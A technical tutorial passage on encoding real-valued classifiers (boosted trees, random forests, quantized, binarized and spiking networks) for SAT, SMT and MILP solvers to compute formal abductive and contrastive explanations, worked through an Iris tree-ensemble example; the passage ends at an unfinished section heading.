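# SAT, SMT and mixed-integer encodings for explaining real-valued classifiers

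## What an explanation query asks a solver

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application. Many classifiers in daily use, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, do so much arithmetic that nobody can tell from the model why it made a particular decision. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions. Popular tools such as LIME and Anchor run the model on a sample of inputs and summarise the pattern. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that the resulting explanation can fit inputs with different predictions, so the same "reason" can cover both a declined loan and an approved one.

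A formal explanation replaces the sample with a proof. "No applicant with this income and this debt can get a different decision from this model" is a mathematical claim about every possible input, and a solver can prove or refute it. A solver is a general-purpose program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or establishes that none exist. Someone must first translate the classifier into constraints in the solver's language, and this translation is called the encoding. When features are real numbers, such as lengths or incomes, several quite different encodings are available, and the choice affects how long the proof takes and whether it holds for the model.

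### A classifier over real-valued features

The set of features is F = {1, …, m}. Feature j takes values in a domain Dⱼ, here usually an interval of real numbers, and the feature space 𝔽 = D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every possible input. A classifier is a non-constant function κ from 𝔽 to a finite set of classes. Given an input x, most classifiers compute a score S(k, x) for each class k and pick the class with the highest score. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is the input whose prediction needs explaining and c = κ(v) is the predicted class.

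A running example comes from *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, in which Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) trained a small boosted-tree model on the Iris dataset. The dataset records each flower's sepal length, sepal width, petal length, petal width and species (setosa, versicolor or virginica). Each decision tree in the model belongs to one species. An input follows the tree's tests down to a leaf, and the number at that leaf is added to the species' total. The model predicts the species with the largest total.

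| Tree | Species | Tests and leaf values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | setosa | petal length < 2.45: 0.42762; otherwise −0.21853 |
| 4 | setosa | petal length < 2.45: 0.29522; otherwise −0.19674 |
| 2 | versicolor | sepal width < 2.95: then petal width < 1.7: 0.36131, otherwise −0.18947. Sepal width ≥ 2.95: then petal length < 3: −0.21356, otherwise −0.03830 |
| 5 | versicolor | sepal width < 2.95: then petal length < 4.85: 0.27994, otherwise −0.11330. Sepal width ≥ 2.95: then petal length < 3: −0.18999, otherwise −0.02829 |
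| 3 | virginica | petal length < 4.75: −0.21869. Otherwise petal width < 1.7: 0.08182, otherwise 0.42282 |
| 6 | virginica | petal length < 4.75: −0.19776. Otherwise petal width < 1.7: 0.08067, otherwise 0.30170 |

For a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, the setosa score is 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284. The versicolor score is −0.40355 and the virginica score is −0.41645, so the model predicts setosa.

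### Abductive explanations, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this class?". It is a set X of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are:

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

and from which nothing can go without breaking the guarantee. For the setosa flower, petal length alone is enough. With petal length at 1.4, both setosa trees take their upper branch, so setosa scores 0.72284 regardless of the rest. The most versicolor can reach is 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, by a flower with narrow sepals and narrow petals, and virginica stays at −0.41645. No other feature matters, and without petal length the guarantee fails, so {petal length} is the only abductive explanation of this prediction.

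A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?". It is a minimal set Y of features whose values, if free to change, can change the prediction while everything outside Y stays put:

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

For the setosa flower this is again {petal length}: lengthen the petals to 3, leave the rest alone, and versicolor wins.

A counterfactual is a concrete input with a different prediction, usually the nearest one:

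minimise ‖x − v‖ subject to x ∈ 𝔽 and κ(x) ≠ c

where ‖·‖ is some measure of distance. A contrastive explanation names features, whereas a counterfactual supplies numbers. The nearest counterfactual for the setosa flower has petal length exactly 2.45, where versicolor wins by −0.40355 to −0.41527. If the distance simply counts changed features, the features that the nearest counterfactual changes form a smallest contrastive explanation. With other distances the two can come apart. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, use a bounded version of the same query to test robustness: does any input within distance δ of v get a different class?

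When features are real-valued, an input may have no nearest counterfactual. Another flower has sepal length 6.5, sepal width 3.2, petal length 5.0 and petal width 2.0. The model scores it 0.72452 for virginica and below zero for the other species. Shortening the petals to just under 4.75 changes the prediction to versicolor, but at exactly 4.75 the prediction is still virginica, so for every such counterfactual there is a closer one. An encoding has to handle this, for instance by accepting an input within a small tolerance of the boundary.

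The virginica flower also has more explanations. Petal length together with either petal width or sepal width guarantees the prediction, and the contrastive explanations are {petal length} and {sepal width, petal width}. Each abductive explanation shares a feature with each contrastive one, and this always holds. Suppose fixing the features in X guarantees the prediction and changing those in Y can change it. If X and Y had no feature in common, the input that changes the prediction would leave all of X at its old values, so X would not guarantee the prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The proof adapts Raymond Reiter's 1987 result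 on diagnosing faulty systems by treating the statements "feature j has value vⱼ" as constraints that can be dropped. An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of these constraints that contradicts a change of class, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal removes the contradiction.

These definitions also apply to real-valued features, although much of the literature assumes that features have finitely many values. Marques-Silva's overview leaves real-valued features aside, and the 2020 duality paper suggests dividing them into intervals. With real-valued features, 𝔽 is infinite, so no program can verify a guarantee by checking every input. An explanation such as "petal length = 1.4" also looks needlessly narrow when the model treats every value under 2.45 alike. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the exact values with sets or intervals, which would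 give "petal length below 2.45". The same sets of features still count as abductive or contrastive explanations, and the hitting-set relationship between them still holds.

### The entailment check

Everything that follows rests on one query, the entailment check: does fixing the features in X at their values force the prediction c? Stated as above, the question is universal, and solvers look for single solutions. A step of elementary logic closes the gap. An "if A then B" holds for all inputs exactly when no input makes A true and B false. So the values in X guarantee the prediction if and only if

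(xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∈ X) ∧ (κ(x) ≠ c)

is unsatisfiable, meaning that no x in 𝔽 makes it true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, built their explanation method on this test, and Izza and colleagues still use it in 2026.

A satisfiable result requires less trust than an unsatisfiable one. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a counterexample, and anyone can run the classifier on it to check whether the class changes. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no such input to test, so the guarantee depends on the correctness of the encoding and the solver, including how they handle rounding error.

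In the Iris model a person can do the check by hand, because the same flower can reach the best versicolor leaves in trees 2 and 5. With a hundred trees, the best leaf of one tree will often require a value that rules out the best leaf of another, so the solver has to find the best combination of leaves that some input can reach. Marques-Silva shows that deciding whether any input receives a given class is NP-complete for a random forest, in which many trees vote, so no known method is fast in every case. The same problem is easy for a single decision tree, because it is enough to pick a leaf with that class and trace the path back to the root.

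### Finding one explanation by deletion

The standard way to find an abductive explanation starts with all features fixed, which trivially guarantees the prediction, and then tries to do without them one at a time:

1. Set X to the full set of features.
2. Pick a feature in X that has not yet had its turn, and free it.
3. Run the entailment check on the features that remain.
4. If the prediction still holds, drop the feature from X for good. If the solver finds a counterexample, put it back.
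5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

On the setosa flower the procedure runs as follows.

| Feature freed | Still fixed | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sepal length | sepal width, petal length, petal width | unsatisfiable | drop |
| sepal width | petal length, petal width | unsatisfiable | drop |
| petal length | petal width | counterexample: sepal width 2.5, petal length 3 | keep |
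| petal width | petal length | unsatisfiable | drop |

This takes four checks, one per feature. A single pass is enough because if the prediction can change while a large set of features is fixed, it can also change while only part of that set is fixed. A feature found necessary early on therefore remains necessary as X shrinks.

The explanation depends on the order in which the features are tried. On the virginica flower, trying sepal width before petal width gives {petal length, petal width}, and the opposite order gives {petal length, sepal width}. Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same effect in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where each of the 784 pixels is a feature. Trying the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right produced explanations consisting of pixels from the lower part of the picture, which were logically correct but of little use to a human reader.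 Removing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different explanation for the same digit.

An explainer can reduce the number of checks it makes. When a formula is unsatisfiable, many solvers can report which fixed values the contradiction used, so the explainer can drop all the others at once. Algorithms such as QuickXplain free whole groups of features together. Whether this helps depends on the case. Ignatiev and colleagues tried it on boosted trees in 2022, saw no benefit in their first results and went back to plain deletion.

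Reversing the procedure gives a contrastive explanation. The reversed version starts with all features free and fixes them one by one, keeping a feature fixed if a counterexample still exists and freeing it again otherwise. The features still free at the end form a contrastive explanation. This also takes one check per feature.

### Finding a smallest explanation

Deletion produces an explanation from which no feature can be removed, but another explanation with fewer features may exist. To find a smallest one, the 2018 paper uses the hitting-set relationship in a loop. The program keeps a list of feature sets, initially empty, and computes a smallest set of features that intersects every set on the list. It then runs the entailment check on this candidate. If the candidate guarantees the prediction, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds the set of free features whose values changed in the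 solver's counterexample to the list and repeats the process.

For the virginica flower, the first candidate is the empty set. Suppose the solver refutes it with a flower that differs only in petal length. The next candidate is {petal length}, which the solver refutes with a flower whose sepal width is 2.5 and whose petal width is 1. The list now holds {petal length} and {sepal width, petal width}, so every hitting set needs at least two features. The two smallest are {petal length, sepal width} and {petal length, petal width}, and either passes the check. The one returned is a smallest explanation because every abductive explanation must hit every set on the list, and so has at least as many features as the candidate.

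Deletion never makes more than m checks, but the loop can need exponentially many rounds because the problem it solves has a different logical form. "Is there a set of at most five features such that for all inputs the prediction holds?" puts a "for all" inside a "there is", which places it on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) observes that modern optimisation solvers can handle it in practice. Izza and colleagues try to reduce the number of rounds by enlarging each failed candidate until adding any further feature would make it succeed. The features left out then form a contrastive explanation, and a small set on the list rules out more candidates than a large one.

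The smallest explanations can be only modestly smaller than those found by deletion. In the 2018 experiments, on neural networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons, explanations for the hepatitis dataset averaged 11.42 of 19 features with deletion and 9.39 with the search for smallest explanations. The average time rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds with the faster of the two solvers. On three of the twelve datasets, the search for smallest explanations did not finish all the samples in half an hour.

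Smallest contrastive explanations are easier to find because both quantifiers are existential. The solver looks for an input from another class that differs from the original in as few features as possible. Izza and colleagues pose this as one optimisation problem per rival class. In their 2026 experiments on tree ensembles, they still allowed 600 seconds per input for this search, compared with 300 for an explanation of any size.

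### The three parts of an encoding

Whatever the solver, the formula behind an entailment check has the same make-up:

(xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∈ X) ∧ Domains(x) ∧ Body(x, S) ∧ (S(k, x) ≥ S(c, x) for some k ≠ c)

The feature domains define which inputs are possible. A real-valued feature may have a lower and an upper bound. If the training program has split a categorical feature into several yes/no features, exactly one of them must be true. If the domains admit inputs that cannot occur, the solver may return impossible counterexamples, and explanations come out larger than necessary, but their guarantees still hold. Leaving out inputs that do occur is more serious, because an explanation's guarantee may then be false. This part must also let the explainer fix and release each feature, because nothing else changes between checks.

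The body of the model connects the features to the scores through the paths and leaf values of a tree ensemble, or the weights and activation functions of a neural network. It is normally the largest part and the one on which encodings differ most. An encoding doesn't need to include everything in the model. For example, many neural networks end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The 2018 encoding omits this layer because it doesn't change which score is highest.

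The condition that another class wins is an inequality between scores. Each score in a tree ensemble is a sum of arbitrary real weights over many trees, which is hard to express in a language without arithmetic. With more than two classes, the prediction is safe only if no rival can win. Ignatiev and colleagues maximize S(k, x) − S(c, x) separately for each rival class k, and the prediction is guaranteed if every maximum is negative. With petal length fixed at 1.4, the maxima are −0.08159 for versicolor and −1.13929 for virginica.

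The "≥" in the condition counts a tie as a counterexample. This is the cautious choice for abductive explanations, since the guarantee then holds however the deployed program breaks ties. The explanation can fail to be minimal, though, because a feature may stay in it only to prevent a tie that the program would have resolved in favour of c. The same choice is less safe for contrastive explanations and counterfactuals, because an input on which two classes tie may not change the prediction.

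### What the solvers accept and return

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each an "or" of true-or-false (Boolean) variables and their negations. It returns an assignment that makes every clause true, or reports that none exists. Clauses can't contain numbers or inequalities, so an encoding must first represent thresholds and scores with Boolean variables. But, as Marques-Silva wrote in 2022, these solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

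A MaxSAT solver takes hard clauses and weighted soft clauses. It returns an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. In an explanation query, the weights can stand for the leaf values of a tree ensemble, so that the maximum is the highest score a rival class can reach.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts "and", "or" and "not" as a SAT solver does, but the statements they connect may come from a theory such as linear real arithmetic, whose statements are linear inequalities over real variables. For example, the solver accepts "petal length < 2.45" directly. It returns either "unsatisfiable" or "satisfiable" with values for all variables, including real ones. Many SMT solvers also let the user add and remove constraints between calls, and some can optimise an objective.

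A solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP) accepts a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every i

where each variable is real, integer or restricted to 0 and 1, and aᵢⱼ, bᵢ and cⱼ are given numbers. It returns a solution with the best objective value or reports that the constraints are infeasible, which for an entailment check means that the guarantee holds. There is no "or" in this language, so the choice between two branches of a tree or two states of a neuron has to run through 0/1 variables. Many MILP solvers also accept indicator constraints, which impose a linear inequality only when a given 0/1 variable has a given value. The objective can stay empty if only the yes/no answer matters, or it can measure the distance to v, in which case the solver returns a nearest counterfactual directly.

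## When a real-valued model can be turned into Boolean logic without error

SAT solvers work only with true and false, so a SAT encoding has to replace each real-valued feature with a finite number of alternatives. The usual method, discretization, cuts the domain of every feature into finitely many intervals. Choosing one interval per feature gives a cell, which is a box in the feature space. The discretization is exact for a classifier κ if all inputs in a cell have the same class:

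x and x′ lie in the same cell → κ(x) = κ(x′)

Under this condition, an entailment check can use intervals instead of numbers and still give the right answer. Suppose the solver finds a cell with a different class in which every feature in X lies in the same interval as its value vⱼ. That cell also contains an input where each of those features equals vⱼ exactly, and that input has the different class too. Conversely, every real counterexample lies in such a cell. The guarantee therefore holds for the whole interval around each fixed value.

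### Tree ensembles have an exact discretization

A tree ensemble uses a real-valued feature only in comparisons with fixed thresholds. The feature can therefore be discretized by cutting its domain into intervals at every threshold that any tree applies to it. If two inputs fall in the same interval for every feature, they pass and fail the same tests and reach the same leaf in every tree, so they get the same scores and the same class. Izza and colleagues call this the key property of tree ensembles.

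In the Iris model, petal length has the thresholds 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85. Petal width has only 1.7, sepal width only 2.95, and sepal length has none. These thresholds divide the input space into 5 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 20 cells, few enough to check one by one. Twenty features with ten thresholds each would give 11²⁰ cells, about 7 × 10²⁰, which is far too many to check individually.

The encoding must assign each threshold to the same interval as the library that trained the model. XGBoost, which trained the Iris model, tests "petal length < 2.45", so a petal length of exactly 2.45 belongs to the interval above. The scikit-learn library tests "≤", which puts the same value in the interval below. An encoding that uses the wrong comparison is wrong only at the thresholds, but the nearest counterfactual for the setosa flower lies exactly on one.

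### The order encoding

The encoding that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2022 has one Boolean variable per threshold and one per interval. For petal length, the threshold variables o₁ to o₄ mean "less than 2.45", "less than 3", "less than 4.75" and "less than 4.85". The interval variables l₁ to l₅ mean that the value lies in the first, second, …, fifth interval. These constraints link them:

- o₁ → o₂, o₂ → o₃ and o₃ → o₄
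- l₁ ↔ o₁
- l₂ ↔ (¬o₁ ∧ o₂)
- l₃ ↔ (¬o₂ ∧ o₃)
- l₄ ↔ (¬o₃ ∧ o₄)
- l₅ ↔ ¬o₄
- l₁ ∨ l₂ ∨ l₃ ∨ l₄ ∨ l₅

Of the 16 ways to set four threshold variables, only five satisfy the first line, one for each interval:

| Petal length | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₄ | True interval variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.45 | true | true | true | true | l₁ |
| 2.45 to below 3 | false | true | true | true | l₂ |
| 3 to below 4.75 | false | false | true | true | l₃ |
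| 4.75 to below 4.85 | false | false | false | true | l₄ |
| 4.85 or more | false | false | false | false | l₅ |

Each line can be written as clauses. The implication o₁ → o₂ is the clause ¬o₁ ∨ o₂, and the definition of l₂ takes three clauses: ¬l₂ ∨ ¬o₁, ¬l₂ ∨ o₂ and l₂ ∨ o₁ ∨ ¬o₂. A feature with n ≥ 2 thresholds needs 2n + 1 variables and 4n + 1 clauses, so petal length needs 9 variables and 17 clauses. A feature with a single threshold needs one variable and no clauses.

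The ordering clauses in the first line prevent the solver from making o₁ true and o₃ false, which would describe a petal both shorter than 2.45 and at least 4.75 long. Without these clauses, a check of whether petal length alone guarantees setosa would return a counterexample that no flower can match. With o₁ true, setosa scores 0.72284, but with o₃ false and a petal width of 1.7 or more, virginica scores 0.42282 + 0.30170 = 0.72452 and wins.

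The trees use the threshold variables directly. If p means "petal width < 1.7" and t stands for the middle leaf of tree 3, the constraint for that leaf is (¬o₃ ∧ p) ↔ t. A further constraint makes exactly one leaf of each tree true. Tree 6 applies the same tests as tree 3, so the two can share their leaf variables. Ignatiev and colleagues note that such repetition is common in XGBoost models. The explainer asserts l₁ to fix petal length at 1.4 and withdraws it to free the feature. The encoding must still add up the leaf values.

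For random forests, Izza and colleagues also describe a version that ties each test to a list of all the intervals on which it holds. These lists get long when there are many thresholds, so Izza and colleagues shorten them by chaining, which rewrites "above the first threshold" as "in the second interval, or above the second threshold". They say the number of clauses grows only linearly with the size of the trees. The number of literals can grow exponentially, but they see no practical problem because the trees are only 3 to 8 levels deep.

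The intervals introduce no error, so an explanation found this way holds for the original ensemble over real-valued inputs, as long as the solver adds the leaf values correctly.

### Oblique boundaries have none

No finite grid of intervals is exact for a classifier on the unit square that outputs "positive" if x₁ + x₂ > 0.9 and "negative" otherwise, because the classifier's boundary is a slanted line. The line contains infinitely many points and the grid has finitely many cells, so some cell contains two points of the line, (a, 0.9 − a) and (b, 0.9 − b), with a < b. A cell is a box, so it also contains (b, 0.9 − a). This third point is positive because its coordinates add up to more than 0.9, while the two points on the line are negative, so the cell contains both classes.

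The same argument applies to every linear model in which at least two real-valued features have non-zero weights, provided that the boundary passes through the interior of the feature space. It usually applies to ReLU networks as well. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is piecewise linear and the boundaries between its classes consist of flat pieces that are generally oblique. SMT and MILP solvers can handle constraints such as "x₁ + x₂ > 0.9" directly, without a grid, which is the main reason to use them for such models.

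### Binning a trained model

A grid can still approximate the slanted classifier if one representative value stands for each interval, or bin. If each feature has two bins, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up, represented by their midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, the binned model has four cells.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum of midpoints | Binned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.5 | negative |
| low | high | 1.0 | positive |
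| high | low | 1.0 | positive |
| high | high | 1.5 | positive |

The input (0.6, 0.8) falls into the high bin for both features. In the binned model, x₁ alone guarantees the positive prediction, because the sum of midpoints exceeds 0.9 whether x₂ is low or high. This guarantee fails in the original model, which classifies (0.6, 0.1) as negative because the sum is only 0.7. In the binned model, x₂ alone also guarantees the positive prediction, but the original model classifies (0.05, 0.8) as negative.

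The binned model swaps the original model's abductive and contrastive explanations. Its abductive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}, and its only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. For the original model, {x₁, x₂} is the only abductive explanation, and changing either feature alone is enough to change the prediction.

The two models agree on 83.5% of the square, and finer bins would raise that figure. But a guarantee covers every input, so one counterexample breaks it, even if the models disagree only in a small region. An explanation computed after lossy binning is therefore true only of the binned model.

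A more careful encoding can still get valid guarantees from a grid by assuming the worst case in each cell, which for a positive prediction means that every feature takes the lowest value in its bin. With both features high, the sum is at least 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so {x₁, x₂} passes the check, while x₁ alone guarantees only 0.5 and fails. Both answers are correct for (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, 0.45) is also positive, but the method can't prove this even with both features fixed, because the lowest values in their bins add up to only 0.5. Guarantees found this way hold for the original model, but the method misses some, and its explanations may include unnecessary features.

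### Training on binned features

If a program bins each feature before passing it to the model, and the model was trained only on bins, the binning is part of the classifier. The bin edges act as thresholds, so the discretization is exact. The explanation is therefore true of the program that makes the decisions, and a statement about a bin translates directly into a statement about the raw number. The explanation would not be true of a separate full-precision model trained on the same data.

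Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks of this kind in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. Each neuron is a logic gate with two inputs, such as "and" or "exclusive or", and training selects the gate from the 16 possible ones. Numerical features enter through a thermometer code, a row of bits in which each bit is set to 1 once the value passes its threshold. These bits work like the threshold variables of the order encoding, but are built into the model's input. Such a network translates almost directly into a SAT formula. For example, a gate z = ¬(x ∧ y) becomes the three clauses z ∨ x, z ∨ y and ¬z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y, and no two-input gate needs more than four. The largest networks in the study had three layers of 300 gates, so the gates account for at most 3,600 clauses.

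Kresse and colleagues checked fairness and robustness, not explanations. Their fairness check searches for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and receive different predictions, at least one with high confidence. For one of the largest models, on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, the solver answered every such query in under 10 seconds. Finding the lowest confidence level at which a model was fair took a series of queries, which finished within eight hours for every model except those on the German Credit data with more than 100 gates per layer. The fairness formulas contain two copies of the network, one for each person, whereas an entailment check needs only one.

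This approach loses resolution because the model treats two incomes in the same bin as identical, even when the difference matters. Kresse and colleagues allowed at most 20 bins per feature, and only five for German Credit, which has more features than the other datasets.

### Fixed-point and quantized networks

Any deployed model runs on a computer with finitely many bits, and a Boolean formula can reproduce the operations on each bit. An exact SAT encoding of the deployed model is therefore possible even when the decision boundary is oblique. The encoding is most practical for networks that use short numbers. Quantization converts a network to such numbers, typically fixed-point numbers of 4 to 8 bits. A fixed-point number with f fractional bits is an integer n that represents n/2ᶠ.

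Rounding changes the classifier. For example, converting the slanted model to fixed point with four fractional bits multiplies every number by 16 and drops the fractional part. The threshold 0.9 becomes 14, and the input (0.45, 0.46) becomes (7, 7). The fixed-point program classifies this input as negative because the sum, 14, does not exceed the threshold. The real-valued model classifies it as positive because 0.91 is more than 0.9. An explanation from a bit-level encoding is therefore correct for the fixed-point program, including its rounding and overflow, but may be wrong for the original network.

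In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) describe a quantized neuron that computes a weighted sum in integers, drops a fixed number of the lowest bits, and then clamps the result between zero and a maximum. Most of the formula encodes the weighted sum. Dropping bits adds no clauses, because the rest of the formula doesn't use them, and clamping adds a comparison and a choice for each bit.

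Addition works column by column, as on paper. Each column has two bits and a carry from the column to its right. The sum bit is true if an odd number of these three are true, which takes eight clauses, one for each combination of their values. The new carry is true if at least two of the three are true, which takes six clauses. For each pair, one clause makes the new carry true if both are true, and another makes it false if both are false. Each column needs 14 clauses and two new variables.

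Long multiplication of two B-bit variables takes B² single-bit products, each encoded in three clauses, and B − 1 additions of B-bit numbers.

| Bits (B) | Clauses for an addition, 14B | Clauses for a multiplication, 3B² + 14B(B − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 216 |
| 8 | 112 | 976 |
| 16 | 224 | 4,128 |
| 32 | 448 | 16,960 |

The weights of a trained network are constants, which makes multiplication simpler to encode. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits to the left and adds nothing to the formula, so 6x = 4x + 2x takes a single addition. If the formula already contains 3x, shifting it by one place gives 6x without any addition. Henzinger and colleagues search for such shortcuts automatically. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) also replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. It groups the positive and negative weights of each neuron so that it needs only one subtraction,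 which made the solver faster. The formula still grows roughly with the square of the bit width, because longer weights contain more ones and every addition becomes wider.

The total number of clauses is still large. A sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs up to 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits to rule out overflow. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and 64 neurons in its first hidden layer. Each sum in that layer needs up to 23 bits, and the layer has 50,176 weights. With one addition per weight, the first layer alone needs about 16 million clauses before simplification.

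Users rarely write these clauses by hand. Many SMT solvers accept arithmetic on bit-vectors, which are fixed-length binary numbers, and translate it into clauses. Henzinger and colleagues used such a solver on the 6-bit network to check whether changing each pixel by at most ε could change the prediction. The older encoding, run with the better of two SAT solvers, solved 92 of 99 cases for ε = 1 but only one for ε = 4. Their improved encoding solved all 99 for ε = 1 and 54 for ε = 4, and the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5.

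Most of that gain came from simplifying the clamping step. The improved encoding first computes a range for each neuron, then removes the parts of the step that the range rules out. Without this simplification, the number of solved cases fell from 318 to 88. It fell only to 315 without allocating the fewest possible bits to each sum, and to 316 without the multiplication shortcuts. The number of either-or choices the solver faces seems to matter more than the number of clauses. Shortening the numbers themselves can still help. Henzinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that leaving out the lowest bit of every variable halved the running time on average.

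Explanation queries are likely to be harder than these tests because an entailment check lets every freed pixel take any value, which widens the computed ranges. In a robustness check with ε = 4, the ranges stay narrow because each pixel can change only slightly.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe puts the problem outside NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this hardness arises when the property concerns individual bits of the output and the bit width is part of the problem, so that a short description can call for exponentially long numbers. If the network already has fixed-width weights, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. Rounding itself therefore does not make verification harder,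 although the earlier result had seemed to suggest that it did. In the fixed-width case, a counterexample is an input of modest length that can be confirmed by running the network once. Explaining a deployed quantized network falls under this easier case.

The SMT theory of floating-point numbers can also encode ordinary 32-bit floating-point programs at the bit level, but Henzinger and colleagues described the methods available in 2020 as extremely inefficient.

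### Binarized networks

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization. Every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1, so the weighted sum becomes a count and needs no multiplication. For example, a neuron might be on when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0, where each input is 0 or 1. Since −x₂ equals (1 − x₂) − 1, the neuron is on exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true.

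Counting still takes many clauses when a neuron has hundreds of inputs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a network with a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses. They compared three solvers that handle the counts differently, using 125 robustness queries whose correct answer is "unsatisfiable", the answer needed to guarantee robustness. The first solver takes clauses, and the second takes pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. The third, which they built, stores each neuron as a single "at least k of these" rule. It tracks how many inputs are known to be true and how many are undecided, and uses those counts to make inferences. Every solver also had to produce a proof for a separate program to check.

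| Form of the neurons | Solver | Solved within 500 seconds | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| clauses | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| pseudo-Boolean constraints | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| native counting rules | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

Encoding the network as clauses worked clearly worst for solving, even though the network is entirely Boolean. The pseudo-Boolean solver found nearly all the answers, but many of its proofs took too long to check. Proof checking did expose a bug in Yang and colleagues' own solver that caused wrong deductions and would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

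Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, computed abductive explanations with both a SAT and an SMT solver. A spiking neuron adds up its input over several time steps, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets to zero, so the Boolean model needs a firing state for every neuron at every step. With 784 pixels, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that is 922 firing states for one time step and 3,688 for four. Kar and colleagues compared their explanations with those of SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. SHAP can give nonzero scores to pixels that have no bearing on the result, while an abductive explanation never includes such pixels.

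The experiments fed in the images in two ways, and the choice affects what an explanation is about. One version turns each pixel on or off at a brightness threshold. The threshold is then part of the classifier, and the explanation holds for the original image. The other version converts brightness into a random series of spikes, so the explanation holds for the network's response to those particular spikes, and the same image could produce different ones next time. With 128 hidden neurons, the random version recognised 92.16% of the test digits over four time steps, against 87.00% for the threshold version.

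## Adding up weighted votes in Boolean logic

Once the thresholds of a tree ensemble have become Boolean variables, a SAT encoding still has to express which leaf an input reaches in each tree and which class gets the highest total. Each leaf needs only a few short clauses. The totals are harder to encode because clauses have no addition operator, and Ignatiev and colleagues treat comparing them as the bottleneck of the whole encoding.

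### Clauses for the trees

Each leaf gets a Boolean variable that is true when the input reaches it. For the middle leaf of tree 3 in the Iris model, the constraint (¬o₃ ∧ p) ↔ t becomes three clauses:

- ¬t ∨ ¬o₃
- ¬t ∨ p
- t ∨ o₃ ∨ ¬p

A leaf at the end of d tests needs d clauses with two literals each and one clause with d + 1 literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A complete tree of depth 3 has 8 leaves and needs 32 clauses with 80 literals in total. One of depth 8 has 256 leaves and needs 2,304 clauses with 6,400 literals.

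In a random forest with majority voting, each tree votes for the class of the leaf that the input reaches, and the encoding can ignore which leaf that was. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) therefore uses one clause per leaf, meaning that if the input passes the tests on the path to that leaf, the tree votes for the leaf's class.

With one clause per leaf, a tree with L leaves and depth D needs at most L(D + 1) literals. Even a lopsided tree, in which every test splits off a single leaf, has only about L²/2 literals. The warning by Izza and colleagues that the number of literals can grow exponentially is therefore too pessimistic. The growth is exponential only when size is measured by depth, since a tree of depth D can have 2ᴰ leaves, and then the number of clauses grows exponentially too.

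The constraint that exactly one leaf per tree is true has the form

Σᵣ tᵣ = 1, summed over the leaves r of the tree

In the version with "↔", this constraint excludes nothing, because any setting of the threshold variables already leads to exactly one leaf. It can still save the solver some work. If the solver has ruled out both leaves of tree 3 for long petals, it can use the constraint to infer immediately that the petals are short. Without the constraint, it would have to try a petal width first.

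The one-way clauses for random forests need a constraint that each tree votes for exactly one class. Without it, the solver could have a tree vote for the rival class as well as its real class, and would return false counterexamples.

### Why the totals are harder than the trees

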